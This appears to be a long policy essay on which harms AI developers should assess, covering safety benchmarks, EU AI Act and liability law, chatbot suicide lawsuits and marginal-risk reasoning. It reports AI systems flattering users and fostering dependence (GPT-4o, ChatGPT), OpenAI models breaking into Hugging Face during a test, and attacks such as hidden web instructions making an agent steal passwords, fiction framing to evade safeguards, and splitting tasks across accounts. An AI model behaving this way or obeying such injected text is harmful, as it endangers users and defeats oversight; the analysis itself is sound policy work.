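Prandi and colleagues first reviewed technical reports and other public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They listed 23 benchmarks that at least one of the companies used. Only MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, appeared in all five companies' documents. BBQ, which tests for social bias, and a biosecurity test from SecureBio appeared only in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, appeared in OpenAI's and Microsoft's. The rest mostly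 measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming.

They then chose six benchmarks to analyse: MMLU, BBQ, TruthfulQA, two tests of reasoning and common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam. This exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions, and none of the reviewed documents mentioned it. A language model sorted the questions from the benchmarks, and human experts labelled a sample of 597 to check the sorting.

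The choice of benchmarks explains some of the result. The six benchmarks don't include the SecureBio test, although two companies used it, or any test in which a model carries out tasks on a computer. A multiple-choice question can't show whether a model would copy itself to another machine, so it is unsurprising that none of the six covers such abilities. This gap shows that a company could not meet the code's requirements with these benchmarks alone, as Prandi and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't show that companies fail to test for loss of control.

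On average across the six benchmarks, hallucination and unreliability account for 92.8% of the relevant questions. But BBQ, one of the six, consists of 58,492 questions about social bias, so bias alone might be expected to make up about a sixth of the average. If each question had only one label, the language model that sorted them must have put many of the bias questions in other categories. The finding that these benchmarks neglect dangerous capabilities is probably sound, but the exact percentages for propensities are less reliable.

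There are many specialised safety tests besides these six. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144, on subjects that include bias, toxic language, power-seeking and sycophancy. Many cover only a narrow part of a risk, and many contain questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. Skilled attackers can also find approaches that a fixed set of questions doesn't include. Some of the prompts in AI Luminate, a benchmark that Vanschoren describes, are private so that developers can't train their models to pass it.

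Vanschoren also argues that a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk, and that a less capable model can still have dangerous tendencies. He recommends that regulators consider safety benchmarks as well as capability when deciding which models need the strictest rules. To limit the cost, developers would run the most expensive tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that will operate in high-risk fields. Regulators would then take some tendencies into account, but emotional dependence would still be difficult to include because it develops in people over months, not in a model's answer to one question.

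The number of benchmark questions doesn't measure how much effort a company puts into a risk. A single exercise in which experts spend a week trying to get a model's help with a weapon could be more informative than 10,000 exam questions. Companies also run many tests they don't publish, some for good reason, since detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker.

Unpublished tests can still miss harms, though. In April 2025 OpenAI had a broad range of private tests, but none was designed to catch flattery. Outsiders learned this only because the model's flattery became obvious and the company explained what had happened.

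### Why developers keep release thresholds for severe risks

Developers give several reasons for not setting release thresholds for every harm. One is that Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on the effects of AI on society. A warning about biological weapons is less likely to be overlooked in a short list than among dozens of smaller problems. This is a reason to keep minor harms out of that policy, but Anthropic could still set release thresholds for some of them in another document.

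Developers' criteria for choosing which risks to assess also favour severe ones. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta looks for outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, new and impossible to repair. OpenAI uses similar criteria but also requires that a risk be measurable. Irreparable harm is the best reason for a strict check before release, because a company can't undo an epidemic or recall a model whose weights are public, though it can withdraw a flattering chatbot.

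Measurability is a weaker reason. A threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, but what a company can measure depends partly on what it has tried to measure. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025 without building a release test for it. It started to add one within days of rolling back that month's update.

The companies also argue that real use reveals some problems better than any test. OpenAI makes this point about subtle changes in tone or style, and the GPT-4o episode partly supports it. The flattery became clear within two days of the full release, and new instructions reduced it overnight. Such quick correction works for faults that soon show up in the chatbot's replies, but much less well for dependence, which may take months to develop and which a heavy user may report as satisfaction.

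## When a user asks for something harmful, is the harm misuse or faulty design?

The harm can be both. Developers handle most everyday misuse through usage policies, but forbidding a harmful request doesn't settle who is responsible when somebody makes it anyway. Under product-safety law, it matters whether the company could have predicted the request and reasonably built in a safeguard. If so, the product may be defective even though the user broke the rules.

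### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems. The developer sets the intended purpose in its instructions, adverts and technical documents. It can define that purpose as narrowly as it likes, but doing so doesn't make people's behaviour less predictable.

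The Act uses the term mainly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. Article 9 requires developers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Suppose a developer sells a tool that ranks job applications, with instructions for managers to read every one. A manager with 400 applications and one free afternoon will probably reject everyone outside the top 20 without reading their applications. The developer has to assess that risk despite the instructions.

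Article 9 also requires the developer to first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, and then control what remains. The developer must give users information as well and, where appropriate, training. So if the developer could easily design the tool not to reject applications that nobody has opened, a warning in the manual is not enough.

These rules don't apply yet, and they won't cover most conversations with a general chatbot. The law on compensation matters more for chatbots.

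### How misuse can reveal a design defect

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the company was careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by children or by a machine operator who loses concentration.

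Take the parent from the first section, who asks a homework assistant about the dose of a medicine. Suppose the assistant gives the adult dose and the child falls ill. The parent's case would have four steps:

1. The assistant is software, so it is a product.
2. The parent used it for something it wasn't made for, but the company sold it to families and could have predicted such questions.
3. A safeguard was feasible. The company could have made the assistant refuse questions about doses and refer people to a pharmacist. Without that safeguard, the assistant was less safe than a family could expect.
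4. The wrong answer caused the illness, and the safeguard would have prevented it.

A "not for medical advice" line in the terms of use would not protect the company, because under the preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The third step is harder if nobody knows of a workable safeguard. The directive doesn't formally require the parent to propose a better design, but a court is less likely to find that people were entitled to expect something no company could build.

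The directive also distinguishes between misuse by the victim and misuse by someone else. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company still owes the victim the full amount. A company whose defective image tool helps a boy torment a classmate therefore can't reduce what it owes her by blaming him.

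The directive has two limits that matter for chatbots. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised, so the man who stopped calling his friends would have no claim unless he developed a diagnosable illness. The preamble also excludes information, such as the text of an e-book, from the definition of a product. It isn't settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as such information. The better view is that a claim about how the chatbot produces its answers concerns the software, since the company chose how to train it and which safeguards to add.

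### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design had drawn him into a harmful dependence on chatbots that posed as people and fictional characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

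Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She ruled that the app is a product to the extent that a claim concerns defects in the app itself, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech.

At this early stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms, so no jury decided the facts and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other courts don't have to follow it, but later plaintiffs could see from it that a claim is more likely to survive this stage if they challenge a design choice rather than particular sentences the app produced.

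### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence through memory, constant agreement and human-sounding empathy, and that it rushed safety tests of the underlying model, GPT-4o. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that OpenAI never ended the conversations. They argue that a safeguard was feasible because ChatGPT already refused other requests, such as those for copyrighted text. They amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide.

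OpenAI replied in November 2025 that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited seeking help with self-harm or getting around safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT. The family says that Adam got around the safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea.

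The terms of use are the weaker part of this defence, because a company that forbids something has usually foreseen that people will do it. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was "so highly extraordinary" that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. It is hard to call a distressed teenager's conversations with a chatbot extraordinary. OpenAI's arguments about causation are stronger, because the family has to show that a safer design would probably have made a difference, and OpenAI can point to the warnings Adam received.

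The same questions arise in many other suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more in San Francisco in October, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. In the same week, eight state attorneys general brought coordinated but separate cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August.

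At the start of December, it was still unclear whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible for such deaths, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*. The Habib case shows how hard it may be to identify the missing safeguard. Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions, and that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. A filter that looks for talk of self-harm would not flag either word.

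### The EU's ban on nudification systems

A court looks at a design defect after somebody has been hurt. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban rests on similar reasoning but applies earlier, when a company puts a system on the market.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the AI Act's amended wording from the EU's Official Journal. Article 5(1)(ba) now covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that show the person taking part in explicit sexual acts, unless the person has freely and explicitly agreed to this and knew what they were agreeing to. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, such as for police investigations.

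The ban obviously applies to apps made for this purpose. A general chatbot or image generator falls under it if all of the following are true:

- such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design, training, architecture, capabilities or features
- users can get them without significant technical modification
- the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report

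This test combines product design, model capabilities and user misuse, which the EU's other rules mostly treat separately. It also covers fake nudes, which the duty to assess systemic risks probably doesn't. The ban applies however simple the model is.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't require a separate risk assessment, but a developer can hardly know whether its system reproducibly produces such images without testing it. For child abuse material, that test could itself be a crime, so the preamble mentions red-teaming as a legitimate activity where national law allows it as a defence.

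The ability to generate images remains legal. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that in a general system, the ban covers only the part that produces the forbidden material.

| Situation | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photos without their consent | Yes |
| A general chatbot undresses people on request and has no adequate safeguards | Yes, to the company that provides it |
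| A general chatbot has adequate safeguards, and its developer corrects the misuse it learns of | No |
| A business uses any AI system in order to make such images | Yes, to the business |
| A business gets such an image by accident while doing something lawful | Not to the business |
| A private person makes a fake nude of a classmate | Apparently not to that person, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use; criminal law may apply |

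Much of what Grok produced on X in January, such as pictures of women in bikinis, would fall outside the ban. The preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, such as the genitals or exposed buttocks. A chatbot's developer doesn't break this rule if someone uses the chatbot to put a stranger in an ordinary bikini, though the picture may humiliate her. The Digital Services Act has no such limit, so X must still assess the harm such pictures do.

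### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher than the 6% under the Digital Services Act and the 3% for breaking the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with €2 million in turnover would pay at most €140,000. This protects small companies from ruinous fines, but it also limits the deterrent for those whose whole business is fake nudes.

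Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law, but regulators will find it easier to change a large chatbot, whose owner has staff and revenue in Europe, than an anonymous website that can reopen under another name.

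Köver describes national authorities as the main enforcers, with the Commission's AI Office coordinating them. In Germany, the enforcer is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has reportedly received more than 40 new posts for AI Act work. Under the preamble, however, the AI Office generally has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, which would include ChatGPT and Grok. The European Commission states that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

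The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before they can read the final version.

### Are "reasonable" safeguards clear enough?

The guidelines matter because the new articles don't define "reasonable and adequate". A developer could face a fine of billions for misjudging two adjectives.

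The preamble partly answers this by listing possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, including when users try to get around them in predictable ways.

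This is clearer than the articles alone, but it sets no number for "sufficiently", and the two conditions can conflict. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but cites an October report that researchers could get around the blocks. If the best available filters still fail often, a developer could match the state of the art without sufficiently reducing the risk. But a fixed limit, such as one forbidden image per thousand attempts, might be strict today and lax in two years, and would give developers no reason to do better. Flexible standards are normal in product safety, and regulators and courts usually make them more precise case by case, which leaves most of the uncertainty with the companies that face the first cases.

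### Was existing law enough?

The EU already had several laws against this abuse. Making and sharing child abuse material was a crime, and a 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise the publication of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. The Commission was also able to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act within weeks of the scandal, without any new ban.

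These laws mostly target people who make or share the images, or platforms that spread them. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supports the ban partly because the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendment, makes a similar point in a statement quoted in Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). He says victims used to have to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and the ban is meant to stop the abuse "at source".

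That reply is convincing for fake nudes of adults. The directive on violence against women doesn't require countries to punish someone who makes a fake nude without sharing it, or the company that sold the tool. The reply is less convincing for large platforms, which already had to assess such risks.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and should have used the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. Neither point shows that the old law was enough, but haste may help explain why so much depends on the preamble and on unfinished guidelines.

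### A working rule

Product liability law and the ban both suggest that whether a developer should treat a harmful request as its own problem depends on who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it, and at what cost. The part about cost resembles a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In symbols, the condition is B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

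The rule works best for a user who types a plain request. Suppose an image generator undresses anyone in a photo when asked, and that a filter would prevent 50,000 fake nudes a year at a cost of €1 million, including the annoyance to customers whose innocent requests it blocks. That is €20 per fake nude, which is less than almost any estimate of the harm to the person pictured. That person can do nothing to prevent such requests, and after Grok, no developer can claim they are unforeseeable. The missing filter is therefore a design fault, though the user is also to blame.

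When a determined attacker defeats strong safeguards, the harm is usually misuse. For example, someone might spend three weeks splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over stolen accounts. The developer knows that people attempt this, but stopping the last few attackers might require checking every customer's identity or refusing a lot of legitimate work.

The result can change when the possible loss is very large. If a €50 million safeguard reduced the chance of an attack that would cause €1 trillion in damage by only one in 10,000, it would prevent an expected loss of €100 million. The safeguard would therefore be worth the money. So when the same attacker succeeds, it could be plain misuse if they get a fake nude, but evidence of inadequate design if they get help with a biological weapon.

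The hardest of these cases is the vulnerable user who breaks no rule. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT had too few safeguards, drew him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If that is what happened, misuse doesn't explain the harm, since people in a crisis are likely to talk about what is on their minds. OpenAI can foresee such conversations, because it has estimated how many users have them. It can also prevent harm more easily than someone who can't tell that he is ill.

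The burden a safeguard places on users depends on what it does. Suppose 0.15% of users are in a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so about 88% of its alarms would be false. That is acceptable if an alarm only makes the chatbot stop agreeing and mention a helpline, but it would be intolerable if each alarm sent the police to somebody's home. The rule therefore supports the mild safeguard but doesn't settle whether to use stronger ones, such as ending the conversation or alerting a relative.

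The rule also doesn't settle how precisely a developer must foresee a harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A developer can easily foresee that some user will eventually plan a shooting, though it is very hard to predict which one. The foreseeable risk is enough reason to require developers to test how their chatbots respond to signs of violence. A duty to identify the attacker would require the company to monitor private conversations much more closely, which would reduce everyone's privacy.

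The rule also doesn't always identify one responsible company. When a shop builds its customer service chatbot on another company's model, the model's developer can train it once, for all its customers, to refuse dangerous requests, while the shop knows who will use the chatbot and for what. Each could reasonably expect the other to act. If the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products, each company could have foreseen the question and prevented the answer at little expense.

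Published model weights raise a similar problem. Köver reports that under the new rules, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. But if a free tool removes the safeguards in ten minutes, the original developer can easily foresee that people will use it. It is unclear whether such a quick change counts as a "significant technical modification", which would take the original system outside the ban. The developer can't recall the weights once they are published, so its only effective precautions are to remove sexual images from the training data before release or not to publish the weights.

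## Which harms should developers be made to assess?

Developers should probably have to look for harm from misuse, design and capabilities, but examine some harms much more deeply than others. Assessing only some of these sources would leave out harms that people already suffer or have reason to fear, though there are good arguments for each narrower scope. People disagree mostly about who can best study a harm, how to compare common harms with rare catastrophes, and how much a company can assess well before a release.

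### Should dangerous capabilities come first?

The argument for starting with capabilities is that some harms are irreversible, so someone has to look for dangerous capabilities before release. Only the developer has the model at that stage, so nobody will find them in time unless the developer tests for them or lets someone else do so.

A short list also gives testers time to examine each risk more thoroughly. Suppose a company has 40 testers and three months before a launch, or 120 person-months of work. It could spend 30 person-months on each of four risks, but only three on each of 40. Three person-months may be enough to run the standard benchmarks on biological weapons, but not to run an uplift study with novices.

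Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois chose a short list of harms. Bengio and colleagues defend the similarly narrow scope of their 2026 review by arguing that careful analysis is especially valuable where so much is uncertain, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, cover the broader effects. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected and is most dangerous when the first clear evidence could be a disaster.

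Ordinary product rules may also come too late. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed rules did not address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this view. OpenAI's models got in during a test, so a check just before a product went on sale would not have prevented it.

A short list of catastrophes leaves out harms that are already happening, such as fraud, fake nudes and biased advice. The reasons for keeping a review of the evidence narrow also don't apply to companies. A UN panel can study bias in published models, but it can't run an experiment on ChatGPT's users or read their conversations. If OpenAI leaves others to assess emotional dependence, they won't have the data to do it. Irreversibility is a good reason to test for severe risks earliest and most thoroughly,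 but it doesn't justify ignoring other harms.

### Should product design come first?

A company decides what its chatbot remembers, how it trains the chatbot to answer, and what happens when a user says goodbye. It can assess the harms from these choices without guessing what a criminal might do. It can also measure the effects of its choices, which is why the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked platforms to include the results of product experiments in their risk assessments.

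The maker of the invented chatbot with a long-term memory could give the memory to 200,000 randomly chosen users and withhold it from another 200,000. If, after three months, 5% of the first group had largely stopped seeing friends, compared with 4% of the second, the memory would almost certainly be responsible, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.13 percentage points between groups this large. In a product with 10 million users, an increase of one percentage point would mean 100,000 more people who had largely stopped seeing friends.

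A university that recruited 500 people for each group would learn much less, because chance alone would produce a gap of at least one point nearly half the time. The company may therefore be the only one able to find small harms to many people, just as it is the only one able to find dangerous capabilities before a release.

A three-month trial can't detect dependence that takes a year to develop, and a company that suspects a feature is harmful can't ethically keep giving it to people just to measure the damage. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who stays at home with a chatbot may be withdrawing from friends, or may never have enjoyed going out.

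A more basic difficulty is that the developer of a model often doesn't build the final product. If a start-up rents a model for its companion app, the start-up decides what the companion remembers and how it says goodbye. Even a company that builds both the model and the product can misjudge how the product will behave in other settings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money at first, but an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine.

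### Is safety a property of the model?

The argument for including misuse is that much of it is predictable. Fraud is the largest category of recorded deliberate incidents, and a few test requests would have shown that Grok undressed people in photos. Yet most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). A legal duty to write such a list would add little work for developers.

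Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that developers can prevent much misuse by changing the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that might mention a project deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation raises the same problem. They cite research in which true but misleading stories increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of true stories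 and add the misleading context afterwards.

They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They had also listed non-consensual intimate images, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person has consented. They add that a developer can still refuse to make any nudes, because wrongly refusing some innocent requests does much less harm than refusing every email. The correction improves the argument by basing it on the harm of mistaken refusals rather than on what models can know.

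Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in testing models and training them to refuse. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, also treats risk as changing with the conditions of use.

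The phishing example is weaker now that attackers can use AI agents. A developer can observe very little of a fraud if its chatbot only writes one email, but most of it if its agent chooses the victims, builds the fake page and sends the emails. The more of a crime an attacker delegates, the more evidence the developer has, unless the attacker splits the work between several accounts or runs an open model.

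Even where the argument holds, misuse still belongs in the assessment, but the developer has to look for it in an account's whole history rather than in single requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is far easier to identify this way, and would require every company that hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Because someone can always misuse a general-purpose model, they would also change red teams' job to finding out what attackers will soon be able to do, early enough for others to prepare.

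### How far can developers foresee the misuse of agents?

Agents can give a developer more evidence of a crime, but they also give attackers more ways to commit one. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish criminals who run their own agents from criminals who hijack somebody else's. In one case they cite, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal passwords and code from a user who had done nothing wrong.

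They argue that even a careful review before release may miss much of this. To avoid detection, people who misuse agents can divide a harmful job into steps that look innocent, or combine several agents that each do a harmless part. The outside evaluations required by the EU's code take place at set intervals, so they are badly suited to misuse that unfolds over a long time. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request. If someone hijacks an agent that gives financial advice, each answer might still sound sensible while the agent slowly steers its user towards a bad investment.

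Gardhouse and colleagues don't conclude that model developers should do less. Developers have far more influence over misuse than the organisations that use their agents, because they decide when to release a new capability and who gets it. But they can't foresee every risk from a particular combination of tools, permissions and surroundings, and the organisations that choose the tools and permissions have only light duties under the AI Act. The article therefore recommends that regulators continuously monitor how agents behave in use.

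This legal analysis is based on examples, so it can't show what share of misuse a pre-release assessment would miss. The examples are still a good reason to treat that assessment as a first estimate.

### How much risk does a release add?

A developer can't fairly take the blame for every scam its model touches, since many would have happened anyway. Marginal risk separates what the release adds:

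marginal risk = probability of harm with the release − probability of harm without it

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate marginal risk. The analyst breaks an attack into steps and uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert opinion to estimate the probability of completing each step without AI, then repeats the estimate with AI and takes the difference. In an invented example, attackers complete the three steps of a cyberattack with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. If a model raises the second probability to 40%, the success rate rises to 2%, and the marginal risk is one percentage point per attempt. But if the model also makes attempts cheaper, so that 300 people try instead of 100, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to six.

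The method works differently for loss of control, because there is no comparable risk without AI. In that case the whole risk is marginal.

Marginal risk should be expressed as an absolute number rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if heart attacks killed 5% more people, that would be far worse than if shark attacks did, because heart attacks kill so many more people to begin with.

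The choice of baseline matters even more. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls it bad policy for open-weight models in particular. If companies also included models that competitors are about to release, each could justify a reckless decision by predicting that the others will be reckless too.

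European transport regulation has a similar rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That works for trains because each generation tends to be safer than the last. The newest AI models may be more dangerous than their predecessors, so comparing each new model with existing ones would let the safety standard fall. The fixed baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic use for some weapons risks avoid this problem.

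Estimates also go out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial risk of non-consensual intimate images. By autumn 2026, cheap open models were among the main tools in a rise in cyberattacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because people can retrain the model and weaken its safeguards. It recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a new comparison.

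For design harms, the natural baseline is the same product without the feature that causes the harm. If a company instead compared its flattering chatbot with a rival's that also flattered people, the flattery would seem to add no risk. Both companies could excuse themselves this way, even though each could fix its own product.

### Comparing 10,000 injuries with a small chance of a million deaths

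Even good estimates don't settle which harm matters more. In an invented example, a product's design flaw seriously harms 0.01% of its 100 million users each year, or 10,000 people. The product's underlying model also creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year.

If one serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, the flaw is as bad as 1,000 deaths a year. Three reasonable rules rank the risks differently.

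| Rule | Design flaw | Possible catastrophe | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only incidents with more than 50 victims | 0, because each incident has one victim | Counts | Catastrophe |
| Add up the expected harm | 1,000 | 100 | Design flaw |
| Give extra weight to large incidents | 1,000 | 100,000 | Catastrophe |

The first rule resembles the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. It would not cover the flaw even if the flaw harmed ten million people one at a time.

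The second rule matches *CENTRY*'s definition of risk as the expected magnitude of harm. This rule ranks the flaw first by a factor of ten. The ranking would reverse only if a death were more than 100 times as bad as one of the injuries.

For the third rule, the table raises the number of victims in each incident to the power of 1.5 before multiplying by the probability. One victim still counts as one, but a million victims count as a billion, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a million victims scores 100,000. The two risks are equal at a power of about 1.17, and any higher power changes their order. The ranking therefore depends on whether a person's aversion to catastrophe is closer to 1.1 or 1.3, which few people could say.

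A reasonable argument for giving some extra weight to catastrophes is that a million deaths at once could destroy the hospitals, companies and governments that survivors need to recover, while a country can treat 10,000 scattered injuries. The counterargument is that each victim loses just as much whether or not others die on the same day.

The arithmetic also makes the probabilities look much more certain than they are. A company can roughly count the people its flaw harms, but nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance of an unprecedented event. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the expected harm would equal the harm from the flaw, and if it were one in a million, the expected harm would be one death.

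Older industries do set such limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable. The invented catastrophe is exactly at that limit, but would kill a million people. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. That is understandable with so little data, but it lets each company choose how averse to be to catastrophe without stating its choice.

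The company can also limit the harm from the flaw after release, but would have no such chance with the catastrophe. If it notices the flaw within a month and removes it, about 830 people suffer instead of 10,000. The company therefore has good reason to study the catastrophe before release and to measure the flaw quickly afterwards, whichever risk it ranks first.

### Broad scope, unequal depth

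A law could require developers to consider every source of harm briefly and then examine a few harms in depth. The closer study would cover harms that are irreversible or widespread, or that only the company has the data to investigate. The maker of the invented chatbot would spend months before release testing the chatbot's ability to find software flaws. It would study users' dependence on the chatbot through a controlled trial and a year of monitoring. For scams, it could review the accounts it had banned and test a limit on what the chatbot's memory stores about third parties.

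Some companies already have frameworks that cover more than catastrophes. According to Bengio and colleagues, the framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes harms from ordinary use, such as discriminatory outcomes or insecure code, and rates each risk from low to very high. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks. These examples show that a framework can include such harms, though not that either company assesses them well.

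Harms to fundamental rights are harder to measure. Ziosi and colleagues explain that capability thresholds suit them poorly because a model's performance doesn't reveal such harms. A high score on a programming test doesn't show whether the model underrates applicants with foreign names. Some researchers propose that panels of people from different backgrounds help decide what is acceptable. That would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't supply the missing measurements.

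The main danger of a broad scope is that companies will write a paragraph on each of 40 harms and learn nothing. The first reports under the Digital Services Act give some support to this worry, since platforms often listed safeguards without evidence that they worked. One remedy is to require companies to give evidence for leaving a harm out. To leave out user dependence, for example, a company would first have to report how many people use its product for several hours a day and what happens to them.

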